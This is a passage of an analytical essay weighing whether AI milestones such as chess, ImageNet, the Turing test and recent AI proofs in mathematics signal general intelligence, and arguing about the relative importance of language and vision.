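By the late 1980s researchers were calling such tasks *AI-complete*. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, a large family in which a fast method for solving any one problem would give a fast method for all the others. In a 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, Erik Mueller similarly claimed that anyone who could solve one of AI's problems could solve the rest. If he was right, a single well-chosen milestone would be enough to show that general intelligence is near.

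No one could fully support the analogy between "AI-complete" and "NP-complete" problems. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert every other problem in NP into it. No one has a method for converting the task of drafting a contract into the task of labelling a photograph. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, later proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. Yampolskiy suggested the Turing test as the defining case, which is at least plausible, since an interrogator can ask for anything that can be expressed in words. For most other tasks, the label "AI-complete" just expressed a belief about how hard they were.

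Vision and language understanding were both commonly listed as problems that would require general intelligence, and there were good reasons to think so. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work out what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. A programmer could add a rule about pens, but other sentences would need other rules, and covering them all seemed to require everything an adult knows. Photographs pose the same difficulty, since telling a shadow from a hole can depend on knowing what usually lies on a pavement. The expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, seemed to confirm that the difficulty was real, because they handled narrow problems but broke down when something unexpected came up.

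Language models now translate such sentences easily. Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes broad knowledge, but he mistakenly thought no machine could acquire it. People still disagree about whether having that much knowledge makes a system generally intelligent.

### Chess and image recognition

Chess provides the strongest evidence against premise 1. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. It clearly lacked general intelligence, so its victory in 1997 refuted the premise.

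Anyone with independent reasons to deny the conclusion of an argument of this form can likewise accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. We can therefore never decide the question from a milestone alone, and we also need to know what else the system can do.

Image recognition failed as a sign of general intelligence for a different reason. The AI-completeness claim was about vision as a whole, but the ImageNet contest only tested whether a system could classify images using a thousand possible labels. By 2015 neural networks made fewer errors on this task than a trained person, who got about 5% of images wrong with five guesses for each. Premise 1 may have been true of vision as a whole, but premise 2 was true only of the contest. The argument works only if T means the same thing in both premises, and turning a task into a benchmark usually narrows it.

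Websites used to check that visitors were human by asking them to read the distorted letters of a CAPTCHA, which software couldn't read. In 2014 Google reported that its software read even the hardest CAPTCHAs correctly 99.8% of the time. Websites then needed a different test, but AI had not reached general intelligence.

### The Turing test

Conversation is harder to reduce to a narrow task, since the interrogator may bring up anything. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling machine from human after five minutes. Machines reached that level in controlled experiments more than twenty years later than he predicted.

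Cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the best-known of these experiments. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a public website where each player talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. With its best prompt, GPT-4 convinced players it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated this in a controlled experiment. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

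Turing's own version is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026) tried that version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with one person and one machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Some models had only minimal instructions, while others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

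| System | Instructions | Interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over the actual person, almost three times in four. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

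That makes premise 2 true, at least for short conversations with ordinary people, but the same results count against premise 1. If the test mainly measured general intelligence, ELIZA wouldn't have scored about as well as GPT-4o, a model that could write software and explain quantum mechanics, and GPT-4.5 wouldn't have doubled its score when given a character to play, which added nothing to its intelligence.

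The interrogators' tactics explain much of the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a participant was human, so a machine had to hide much of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. If so, the character instructions concealed a failure of intelligence.

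Defenders of the test can ask for a better version. Jones and Bergen propose conversations that last for hours, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and a chance to practise. Interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions were right most often, so trained people might well identify the same models as machines. Passing a day of questioning by specialists would be much stronger evidence than passing five minutes of questioning by a student.

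### Research mathematics

Research mathematics looked like a safer choice of milestone. Nobody can look up a proof that doesn't exist yet, and the best mathematicians have tried for generations to solve the most famous open problems without success.

In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. A research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new result on a related problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* described an AI proof of a weaker statement, which human experts had been able to understand. The full hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, while the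 weaker one only rules them out of the outer part of the strip where they could otherwise lie. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed about three months after the August failure.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the result written in Lean. In October the company released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Like the Riemann hypothesis, both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, though the Yang–Mills proof covers only half of its problem.

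A proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) rules this out for Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.

These checks show that the theorem is true, but not how much general intelligence the proof took, or whose it was. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days. He had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the analogous case for prime numbers. Claude then went further than he had and supplied decisive steps. A mathematician and a model did T together, so premise 2 is not quite true. The Yang–Mills proof raises a similar issue. Douglas,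 Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

There is also a reason to doubt premise 1. A program can check a formal answer in mathematics quickly and reliably. Developers can train a model on the results of these checks, and the model can try many approaches and discard the failures. An ability developed this way might not carry over to running a hospital, where nobody learns for months whether a decision was right.

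*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) makes the strongest claim for the proof's significance. That claim may prove correct for mathematics. But Romero also reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians still don't have an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

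Critics could dismiss Deep Blue because it could only play chess. That objection is much harder to make against Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software and designs electronics. Some people now say that AGI has already arrived.

### Moving the goalposts

Each time premise 1 fails, someone complains that the critics have moved the goalposts. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

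The complaint is sometimes fair. Someone who spent years saying that only a thinking being could play great chess, and then dismissed Deep Blue, owes an explanation. A good one is that solving T showed us that T required less than we thought. Nobody knew in 1979 whether search would be enough to beat the world champion, but everyone knew by 1997, and anyone who changed their mind about premise 1 at that point was learning from the result.

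To tell whether a critic has learned something or is evading the evidence, we can ask why they changed their opinion. A good reason refers to how the system works or what else it fails to do, and it has consequences we can check. For example, if Deep Blue won by searching through chess moves, it should have been useless for translation, and it was. A critic whose only reason is that a machine succeeded could never accept any achievement as evidence.

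The record is also a reason to doubt new milestones. Able people defended Premise 1 for chess and for the Turing test, and they were wrong both times. Anyone who now says that only a general intelligence could run a profitable company should expect to be wrong too, unless they can explain why this task has no shortcut.

### The argument in probabilities

A probabilistic argument works better here than a yes-or-no one. Premise 1 sets the chance of a system doing T without general intelligence at zero, and nobody should be that sure. The odds formula given earlier allows any value. It can also be used to estimate how likely it is that AGI is near, which matters more to most people. A milestone can be evidence of that even if the system that reaches it has no general intelligence.

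This example starts with the same estimate as before, a 20% chance that AGI is near (odds of 1 to 4), and uses a milestone that is 90% likely to have happened by now if AGI is near. If the milestone is 60% likely to have happened even with AGI far off, seeing it happen multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, or 27%. If the milestone is only 10% likely to have happened with AGI far off, the multiplier is 9, the odds become 9 to 4, and the estimate rises to 69%.

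The same numbers also show what to conclude if the milestone fails to appear:

| Chance of the milestone if AGI is far off | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

For the milestone in the first row, absence is stronger evidence about how near AGI is than arrival. People celebrate milestones when they happen but seldom note when an expected one doesn't arrive on time, so they probably overlook a good deal of evidence that AGI is further away.

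The formula also shows when moving the goalposts is justified. A reader of Hofstadter in 1979 might have thought that, if AGI were not near, a machine would have a 10% chance of playing champion chess. Deep Blue's win would then have raised that reader's estimate that AGI was near from 20% to 69%. After learning how the machine worked, the reader might have decided that faster computers would probably have won anyway and raised the 10% to 85%, which lowers the estimate to 21%. That drop is the right response to what the reader learned about the machine, though it might look like bad faith to an onlooker.

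A better version of the complaint is that a critic who dismisses each milestone as weak evidence could miss their combined effect. Five independent milestones that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together raise the estimated probability that general intelligence is near from 20% to about 65%. But the milestones of recent years are far from independent, because language models gained many of their abilities from the same training runs. Once we know that a model can write good essays, learning that it can also summarise them adds very little evidence.

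### What AI researchers expected

These calculations need an advance estimate of how likely a milestone is without AGI. A series of surveys offers some evidence of how well experts can judge such things. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In the spring of 2016, 352 of those contacted, or 21%, responded. The survey covered 32 milestones, and each respondent estimated dates for a few of them. It also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks.

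Both surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each, including the results of a survey in 2022:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the two columns should be close together, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that some people may have considered physical work only when the question was about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Respondents had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation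 seem further off.

The 2016 answers contradict each other even more clearly. Respondents thought machines would probably beat people at every task within 45 years, but they expected it to take 80 to 124 years to automate the job of AI researcher, depending on the region where they had studied.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The exact dates deserve little weight because rephrasing the question can double the estimate.

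### Forecasts and outcomes

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning predictions whose outcome is known, so nobody can say how far to trust its methods. A few forecasts from the older surveys can now be checked, though judging them takes some interpretation because the wording of the tasks is often ambiguous.

| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | What happened |
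|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | 2022 | The date passed without it, and robots in 2024 demonstrations were still slower than people |
| Write simple, readable sorting programs from a specification | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this by 2021 |
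| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best person had scored 90 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help | 2023 | 2050 | AI systems solved such problems in 2026, but a mathematician guided the Riemann proof |

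The near-term forecasts were off by a few years. The two long-range forecasts, both about mathematics, look about 25 years too late, though the second is not strictly settled. Respondents in 2016 had the excuse that modern language models didn't exist yet, but those in 2023 had used GPT-4 and still put the famous open problem 27 years away.

Respondents also got the order wrong, which matters more for choosing milestones. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded in the Putnam math competition, but it succeeded in the Putnam first. They had apparently judged difficulty partly by what people find hard. Tasks that any adult can do are often the harder ones for machines, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

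It's unclear what the early success in mathematics implies about AGI. The 2016 respondents placed the Putnam 11 years before high-level machine intelligence. If every milestone is arriving 25 years earlier than they predicted, they should now expect high-level machine intelligence in about 2036. But competition mathematics may have been easier for AI than they thought, in which case their other dates could still be right. The survey can't settle this because respondents estimated when each milestone would arrive, not how likely it would be if AGI were still far away. Forecasters could record those probabilities, which the formula requires, along with their reasons, before the next milestone arrives.

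The wording needs the same care, because whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts towards the 2023 forecast depends on the phrase "without more input from humans".

A task is a better sign of AGI if somebody has looked hard for a shortcut and not found one. Its difficulty for people is a poor reason to choose it. Requiring one system to do several unrelated tasks also helps, because a shortcut for one is unlikely to work for the rest. For example, the fact that proofs are easy to check helps a model with mathematics but not with folding a shirt. A single system that learned an unfamiliar job over several months, from the vague and late feedback that new employees get, would therefore be better evidence that AGI is near than another prize-winning proof.

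## The case for language

Fooling an interrogator for a few minutes is weak evidence of general intelligence, but the best argument for ranking language first doesn't depend on it. It is an argument about enabling power:

1. Text records the results of a great deal of human reasoning.
2. A model has to learn some of that reasoning to predict text well.
3. Instructions in language let one system do many tasks.
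4. So language has made more capabilities reachable than any other milestone.

Someone could accept the first three statements and still reject the conclusion, because it compares language with other capabilities. It also needs evidence that seeing or drawing made fewer things possible, and that the gains came from language rather than from bigger computers or better training methods.

### What text contains

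Someone writing a repair manual leaves out most of what they saw and keeps what they think matters. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sergey Levine explained why this selection helps a model learn. Levine is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence. A model that has to predict what a camera pointing out of a window will record next could learn how pedestrians behave in crowds, or it could learn about the ice particles in the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. A model trained on text is more likely to learn what people care about, because the writer has already picked it out.

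Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also argues in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* (2024) that pictures contain more unpredictable detail than text does, so a model's loss on them stays higher. The glass in a picture might be red or green, for example, and no amount of training will let a model predict which, so it should learn the shape of the glass and leave the colour to chance.

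Writers also leave out things a machine may need. Researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality, according to The Decoder, and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know objects only by their shadows. Reading a book doesn't teach someone to ride a bicycle, for example. But text can contain very little about balance and still be full of reasoning, so the objection doesn't refute premise 1. It limits what a system can learn from text alone, and it matters most for manual work.

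Neuroscience offers a more interesting objection. In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue, partly from brain scans, that people don't need language to think. A group of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds strongly when people read, listen or speak, but hardly responds when they do sums, solve logic puzzles or work out what somebody else believes.

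The other part comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, often a stroke. In the most severe cases, people can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three such men in 2005. The men had trouble with sentences like "the man killed the lion", in which swapping the nouns reverses the meaning, but they could still do subtractions in which swapping the numbers changes the answer, as well as sums with brackets. Conversely, some people speak fluently despite serious difficulty with reasoning.

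The men with aphasia had learned arithmetic before they lost their language, probably with a lot of talking. Their cases show that people can reason without language, but not that people could learn to reason equally well without it.

The worry for AI is that training on text might produce only the equivalent of the brain's language areas. Yet the article's title suggests an answer. If people use language to pass on thoughts they formed by other means, then text is full of those thoughts, which is premise 1. Whether a neural network learns them along with the grammar depends on whether they help it predict text.

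### What prediction teaches

A network trained to predict text sometimes learns other skills. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, the network was also a state-of-the-art system for telling whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had designed it for that. An angry review continues differently from a happy one, so tracking the mood reduces the network's prediction error.

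Reasoning is much harder than recognising a bad mood, and Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, doubts that a system can learn to do much more than the latter by predicting text. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), he argues that if a network can predict text with something easier to learn than a model of the world, it probably will. People reject the sentence "the fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A system that has never seen either object could instead learn a rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges and forbids the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of objects and appear to understand size. Spiegel conjectures that language models learn rules like these on an enormous scale.

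Special rules are not easier to learn. A vocabulary of 10,000 nouns has about 100 million ordered pairs, most of which never appear in any text. A network that learned one rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers, and it could also judge pairs it had never seen, such as a teapot in an accordion. Whether one thing fits inside another depends on more than size, but size is a small piece of a model of the world, and by Spiegel's own principle a network should tend to learn it. Networks may not always find the more compact solution, and they probably learn a mixture of real regularities and special cases.

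Researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, without showing it a board. They could then work out the position of the discs from the numbers inside the network. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position. So the network had learned something like an internal model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

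Spiegel has two replies. First, a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas no description of a kitchen determines the whole kitchen. That is fair, and it means Othello doesn't prove that text models know the physical world. Second, later analysis found the network relying on rules that don't hold in every game, such as that B4 is empty "if the token for B4 does not appear before A4". This objection is weaker, because many rough rules that together give the right position most of the time amount to a rough model of the board. Premise 2 only requires the network to learn some of the reasoning behind the text.

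People often put the objection more bluntly and say that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers that this confuses levels of explanation. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, and on one level the brain works by predicting its next sensory input. Neither fact explains much about how a person solves an equation. Similarly, knowing what a network trained on reveals little about what it learned, so we have to test it.

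### GPT-3 and what followed

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, and its results changed many researchers' minds. Until then, a developer who wanted a program to answer trivia questions would usually take a network already trained on a lot of text and train it further on thousands of examples of the task. Translation would need another round of training and another copy of the weights.

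With *few-shot prompting*, the developer puts the examples in the input instead. A prompt might contain a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an untranslated English word. The most likely continuation is the French for that word, so GPT-3 produces it. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model's weights don't change. *Zero-shot* prompting gives the model an instruction but no examples.

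On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples and 71% with a few dozen. The best earlier system in OpenAI's comparison scored 68%, and unlike GPT-3, it was trained specifically for the task and could look things up. On one test of word meanings, though, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with examples.

The arithmetic results are more informative about premise 2. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and only 9% of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the sums, OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Some of the wrong answers also looked like a failure to carry the one, which is a mistake in calculating rather than remembering. GPT-3 had apparently learned an unreliable method of addition from text, though nobody had set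 out to teach it.

In *Interviews & Essays*, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, called the past year the first in which general-purpose models became economically useful, citing GPT-3 as the example. Few-shot prompting soon mattered less, because in January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, and users could just ask for what they wanted. ChatGPT brought the same idea to the public that November.

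Researchers at Google found in 2022 that the examples could also teach a model *how* to answer. When they gave PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, eight school mathematics problems with only the answers, it solved 18% of new problems. When the examples included the working, PaLM wrote out its own working and solved 57%. Developers later trained models to do this without examples.

A sceptic about premise 3 could say that language is only a convenient way to control a system, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go. This is hard to test with GPT-3, because the same training produced both its ability to follow a prompt and its ability to translate or add. Robots are a better test, since they have to get their motor skills from other training. Levine told Patel that once one of Physical Intelligence's models was good enough, people could improve it by standing next to the robot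 and telling it to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. Before that, they had to teach it by operating the robot remotely. Language was therefore a way to teach the robot as well as control it, but only after other training had taught it to move.

### Fluency and understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes this *ELIZA effect* as a tendency to attribute human qualities to any system that produces coherent text. If people did this with ELIZA's canned replies, they may be doing it with modern models too, and the whole case for language might rest on human qualities the models don't have.

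Spiegel explains well why the illusion is so strong. Someone who is well read and good in conversation usually also has a decent attention span and some grasp of what other people are thinking. So fluency is a reasonably good sign of general ability in people, but it need not be in a language model, which may produce the same sentences by entirely different means.

This objection is a reason to judge language models by tests in which style doesn't affect the score, rather than by impressions. Such tests include arithmetic, writing programs that must run, and writing proofs for Lean, which rejects a proof with a gap however elegant it is. Language models have done well on all three. The objection still mostly holds where nobody checks the answer properly, as with much legal advice and most school essays. Claims that language has "unlocked" those fields deserve some skepticism, because errors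 in good prose are easy to miss.

*Lost in Translation* adds that developers may have trained a model specifically for the benchmark. That is a reason to use fresh problems. The paper also says that good behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. This matters a great deal to anyone asking whether models understand as people do, but much less to anyone ranking capabilities by what they make possible, because a working program is just as useful whatever mechanism produced it.

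### Why video models fell behind

Sherry Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) observed in *Position* that text and video are both abundant online and that models can learn from both by prediction. If predicting text teaches a model about arguments, predicting video should teach it about gravity. Yet language models had already had a large effect on the world, while video generation had stayed mostly in entertainment.

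Some researchers had expected more from video than from language. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, worked on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

Levine took up the puzzle in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. Levine thinks language models more likely succeed by copying some of the results of human learning than by having a simple training method that resembles it. People form concepts and habits of reasoning through years of experience, and they leave traces of these in what they write. A model that learns to predict the writing reconstructs some of the concepts and reasoning without having to discover how people acquired them. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video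 model has no such traces to copy, so it has to learn which of the millions of changing pixels belong to a falling cup.

The argument supports the claim that language enables other capabilities. But if language models took a short cut by learning from what people had written, their success doesn't show that anyone has found a way for machines to learn about the world as people do. Such models should be strong on subjects that people have written about at length and weak on skills that people never put into words. The record fits this prediction fairly well. Language models did well in competition mathematics while robots were still slow at folding laundry.

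LeCun gave Gamble a different explanation in *AI for the Real World*. He said that predicting the next token works because symbols are discrete and compressible, and the physical world is neither. He says he spent about ten years failing to predict video pixel by pixel. The two explanations are compatible, but discreteness can't be enough, and what the symbols record must matter as well. Proteins are also sequences of discrete symbols, from an alphabet of 20 amino acids, and models trained on them have become very useful to biologists without learning to discuss anything else.

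Later stages of training help explain how a model that learned by copying human reasoning could prove things that no human has proved. They reward successful attempts, which lets the model improve on what it copied. This works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence is right. A system choosing at random would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. If knowledge from text narrows each step to two sensible options, it would succeed about once in a million attempts (2^20), which is feasible.

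Yao Shunyu, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, made a similar argument from experience in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. OpenAI had used trial and error to train a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but the skill didn't carry over to using a web browser. Yao concluded that this approach had lacked prior knowledge, which training on language supplied. In a 2025 interview summarised by the blogger sword865 in *VLMs and the Evolution of Reasoning*, Yao, who had started out in computer vision, called language the most important tool people have invented for generalising from one problem to another.

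### What the spending on computing shows

Developers' budgets changed at about the time GPT-3 appeared. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, went into training each notable model. The table compares the largest language model and the largest vision model released by the end of each year, excluding models that combine the two.

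| End of | Largest language model | Largest vision model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B, 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | ViT-G/14, 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 34 |
| 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | CoCa, 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 37 |

Standalone vision models never caught up with language models. The comparison means less after 2022, because the largest models began to handle images as well as text. The largest model on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and counts as both a language model and a vision model.

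Companies sometimes spend heavily on things that don't work, so these computing figures alone can't establish that language is more important. The chatbot boom can't have started the gap, which opened more than two years before ChatGPT. Epoch AI credits the success of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. But the transformer can't fully explain the gap either, because Google had a good one for images by October 2020 and trained it with about a seventieth of GPT-3's computing.

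*Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* offers a better explanation. Yang says developers were willing to build bigger video models but thought most of the designs weren't worth scaling up. He compares those designs to BERT, a language model popular in 2019 that filled in missing words. No matter how large developers made it, BERT couldn't have written an article. He also thought diffusion, the usual method for generating pictures, would never amount to AGI, however large the model. GPT-style models, by contrast, kept acquiring abilities as they grew.

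On this reading, the figures reflect what well-informed people expected to gain from more computing, which is some evidence of enabling power. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a field that gets 37 times as much computing will probably reach more milestones, whatever its intrinsic merits, and each success attracts more money. Quartz reports that the largest investments still go to language model companies, while world models, which predict how a situation will change, remain "a side bet".

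### Language first, other abilities later

By April 2026 OpenAI had shut down its video generation product. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the Sora video models belonged to a different branch of technology from the GPT series and that the company didn't have enough computing power for both. OpenAI kept image generation, which runs on the GPT design, and continued research on Sora for use in robotics. Brockman also said that the question of how far text models could go was settled, and that they would reach AGI. Because he has a company to promote, the closure of a well-known product is more credible evidence of what OpenAI believes than his prediction.

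Systems that build other abilities on top of a language model provide more direct evidence for premise 4. Physical Intelligence's robot model π0 started from a vision encoder and Gemma, a language model that Google gives away, and the company added a module that produces movements. Levine told Patel that the main benefit was prior knowledge. Such a model can make a reasonable guess about what happens to someone who walks past a sign saying the floor is slippery, which no driverless car could have done in 2009. Moonshot AI also started with a language model. Its *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model made by training an existing model further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

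These systems show that language is a good foundation, but not that it was the only possible one. π0 also needs its camera and its movement module. A robot that could talk but not see would be no use in a kitchen, so by the strict "but for" test, vision is just as necessary there as language. Language is needed more widely, though, because software, mathematics and most office work depend heavily on it and much less on sight.

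In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, calls the combination of transformers and next-token prediction the decisive breakthrough and asks whether it can extend to images, video and everything else. If it can, language may come to look like just the first area where a general method worked, as photographs were for large neural networks with AlexNet. The parallel is imperfect so far, because large neural networks soon worked about as well on speech and translation as on photographs, while predicting video has not yet produced a model with the range of a language model, although some video models can now do tasks from an instruction alone.

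Yang thinks that adding images to a language model often doesn't make it smarter and can even reduce its intelligence, according to sword865's summary of a 2025 interview. The computer vision researcher Zhang Xiangyu blames the way developers train these models. Much of the data pairs pictures with poor captions, and models learn to answer without working through what is in the image. Zhang points to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while reasoning about it, and did better as a result. If Zhang is right, vision has made fewer capabilities possible than language has partly because developers haven't learned how to train for it.

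## The case for visual perception

Zhang's explanation is compatible with the view that vision matters more than its record in multimodal models suggests. People who hold that view usually argue that image recognition started the current AI boom, that seeing and moving evolved over a far longer period than language, or that a small child takes in as much data through its eyes as a language model gets from all its text. These claims are independent of one another and support different conclusions.

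### AlexNet and the start of the boom

The ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and counted an error when all five of a program's guesses about a new photograph were wrong. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, cut it to 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. Nearly all the serious entrants soon switched to neural networks, and by 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%.

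Little about AlexNet's design was new. In 1989, LeCun had trained a smaller network of the same kind to read handwritten digits. Krizhevsky had far more labelled pictures, and he trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, calls ImageNet one of three elements that made modern AI possible, along with neural network algorithms and graphics processors. Li led the work on ImageNet, so she has an interest in its reputation, but few people in the field would disagree.

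Only one of those three elements involves vision, though, and neural networks had already succeeded at speech recognition. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used one to transcribe phone calls and cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers. Image recognition made the same switch to neural networks in 2013.

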